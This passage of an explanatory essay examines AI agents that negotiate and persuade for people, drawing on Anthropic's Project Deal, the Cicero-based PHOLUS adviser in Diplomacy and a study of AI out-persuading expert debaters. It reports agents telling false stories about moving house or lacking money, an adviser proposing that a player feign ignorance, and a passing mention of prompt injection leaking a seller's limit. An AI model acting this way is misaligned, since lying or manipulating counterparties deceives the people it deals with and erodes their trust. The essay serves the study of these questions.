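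The company also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Both differences are substantial in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

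The people whom Haiku represented didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus's clients rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could be chance. Satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard for people who delegate, because they don't see the better deal their agent missed.

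In Anthropic's study, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices. By contrast, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues found that delegation preserves and amplifies differences between the people who write the instructions. Anthropic's study had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Anthropic didn't count lies, but its published examples contain some false statements. One agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply because "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online, much like Cicero when it claimed to have a girlfriend. Another agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, said it had up to $100 for a bike and then pleaded, "I ain't got much". This probably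 fooled nobody, because everyone knew that the traders were Claude and had the same budget, but the same plea to a stranger would be a lie about money.

The participants were volunteers from one company, and one asked his agent to be nice because he would see the others at work. An agent that sells to strangers has much less reason to be honest.

### The lowest price

An agent's principal is the person it acts for. The agent owes its principal loyalty, so it should seek a good deal and keep their secrets. It also owes the other side honesty, so it shouldn't cause false beliefs in order to profit from them. These duties seem to conflict when a buyer asks, "What's the lowest you would take?"

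In an invented example, the owner of a bike tells her agent, "Try to get $70, but take $50 if you have to." The agent doesn't know the most the buyer would pay, which is equally likely to be $60, $70, $80 or $90. It could reply in several ways:

- **Tell:** "$50." The buyer then pays $50.
- **Refuse:** "I don't discuss my limit, but make me an offer." The two sides then meet halfway between their limits.
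- **Mislead:** "The owner told me to get $70." This is true, but the buyer takes $70 for the limit.
- **Lie:** "$70 is the lowest I'm allowed to accept."

After misleading or lying to a buyer, the agent sells for $70 if the buyer can afford it. If the buyer can pay only $60 and walks away, the agent calls them back and accepts $60. The owner's profit is the price minus $50.

| Buyer's limit | Tell | Refuse | Mislead or lie |
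|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $5 | $10 |
| $70 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| $80 | $0 | $15 | $20 |
| $90 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| **Average** | **$0** | **$12.50** | **$17.50** |

Telling the buyer that the seller would accept less is honest but disloyal to the seller. Misleading the buyer earns as much as lying and is harder to prove, but it leaves the buyer with the same false belief and the same loss. Refusing to answer is both honest and loyal, as long as the agent always refuses. If it refused only when the seller would accept less, a buyer could infer that from the refusal.

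Honesty costs the owner $5 per sale compared with lying, but she can recover half of that by setting a real minimum of $70 that the agent sticks to. The agent can then truthfully say that it won't take less. It loses the buyer with $60 and earns $20 from each of the others, for an average of $15. Firmness can often achieve what people expect to achieve by lying. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents played the same games, and the statistical agents earned the most with aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected.

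With a firm price, the owner also needn't tell the agent about the $50, so the agent can't leak her limit to someone using prompt injection.

The remaining $2.50 depends on buyers believing the lie. A buyer who has learned that the agent always lowers its price will walk away, wait for the call and pay $60, leaving the seller a profit of $10. If a share *s* of buyers know this, lying earns an average of 17.5 − 7.5*s* dollars. That is more than a firm price earns only if fewer than a third of buyers know, and more than refusing earns only if fewer than two thirds do. A private seller may never deal with the same buyer twice, but one model may bargain for millions of sellers, so buyers have many more chances to learn how it bargains.

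Until they do, the honest agent's principal is worse off. She should at least know beforehand that her agent won't lie for her, so that she can set a firm price or haggle herself. Anthropic writes that the legal and policy frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet, so for now developers largely decide how an agent answers the buyer's question.

### An adviser for novices

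An agent can also advise a person who does their own negotiating. Gu and colleagues tested PHOLUS, an adviser based on Cicero, with 41 people over 117 hours of play. Whenever a player sent a message, PHOLUS read it and recalculated its advice. It was designed to help the player gain supply centres, so the player had less reason to suspect a trick than when Cicero was an opponent.

The suggestions seem to have helped novices a good deal. Usually three or four of the seven players are eliminated, and novices tend to be among the first. In the five games where novices received suggestions for both moves and messages, only one novice was eliminated. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Five games are very few, but the result fits the small average gains that the researchers estimated across all twelve games.

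On average, 80% of the novices' planned moves matched the suggestions at the start of a turn, but this fell by ten percentage points by the end, so they weren't following the advice blindly. Experienced players accepted only 6.4% of the suggested moves.

A person who reads each message before it goes out can also stop a dishonest one. In one game, Italy took Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. PHOLUS suggested that Italy feign ignorance with replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored the suggestion, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and held the city. The agents in Project Deal had no such check because their owners couldn't intervene.

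Even here the shared interest was incomplete, since advice could serve a player's score and still misjudge what the player wanted. Cicero sometimes suggested attacking the power a player hoped to ally with. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served Cicero's aims more than the player's and was less useful to people willing to give up some of their own gains for mutual ones.

### When machines out-persuade experts

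Cicero was only about half as good as people at getting human players to change their orders. Other AI systems have since proved far more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat about it with a person or an AI, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, beat them by a further 4.6 points.

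The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave about 7 pence more after talking to the fundraisers than after a neutral chat, and 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6. The AI's effect was therefore roughly three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

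The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more.

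Cicero wrote short, humanlike messages and never had this advantage, so its weak persuasion is little guide to what a current model could do if it were free to write at length. But the new results don't show that such a model could talk Germany out of attacking the North Sea. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a machine. A Diplomacy player who takes bad advice may lose a supply centre to the adviser, and the people who resisted Cicero knew that a machine was playing. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested.

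When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would be less of a problem for a machine in Diplomacy, because a player needs to stay persuaded only until orders are submitted.

Participants could barely tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. These results remove one deterrent to lying, but they also mean that a truthful persuader gives up little as long as it has enough true things to say. There are usually plenty in an argument about policy, but a seller who wants $70 for a bike worth $50 may soon run out.
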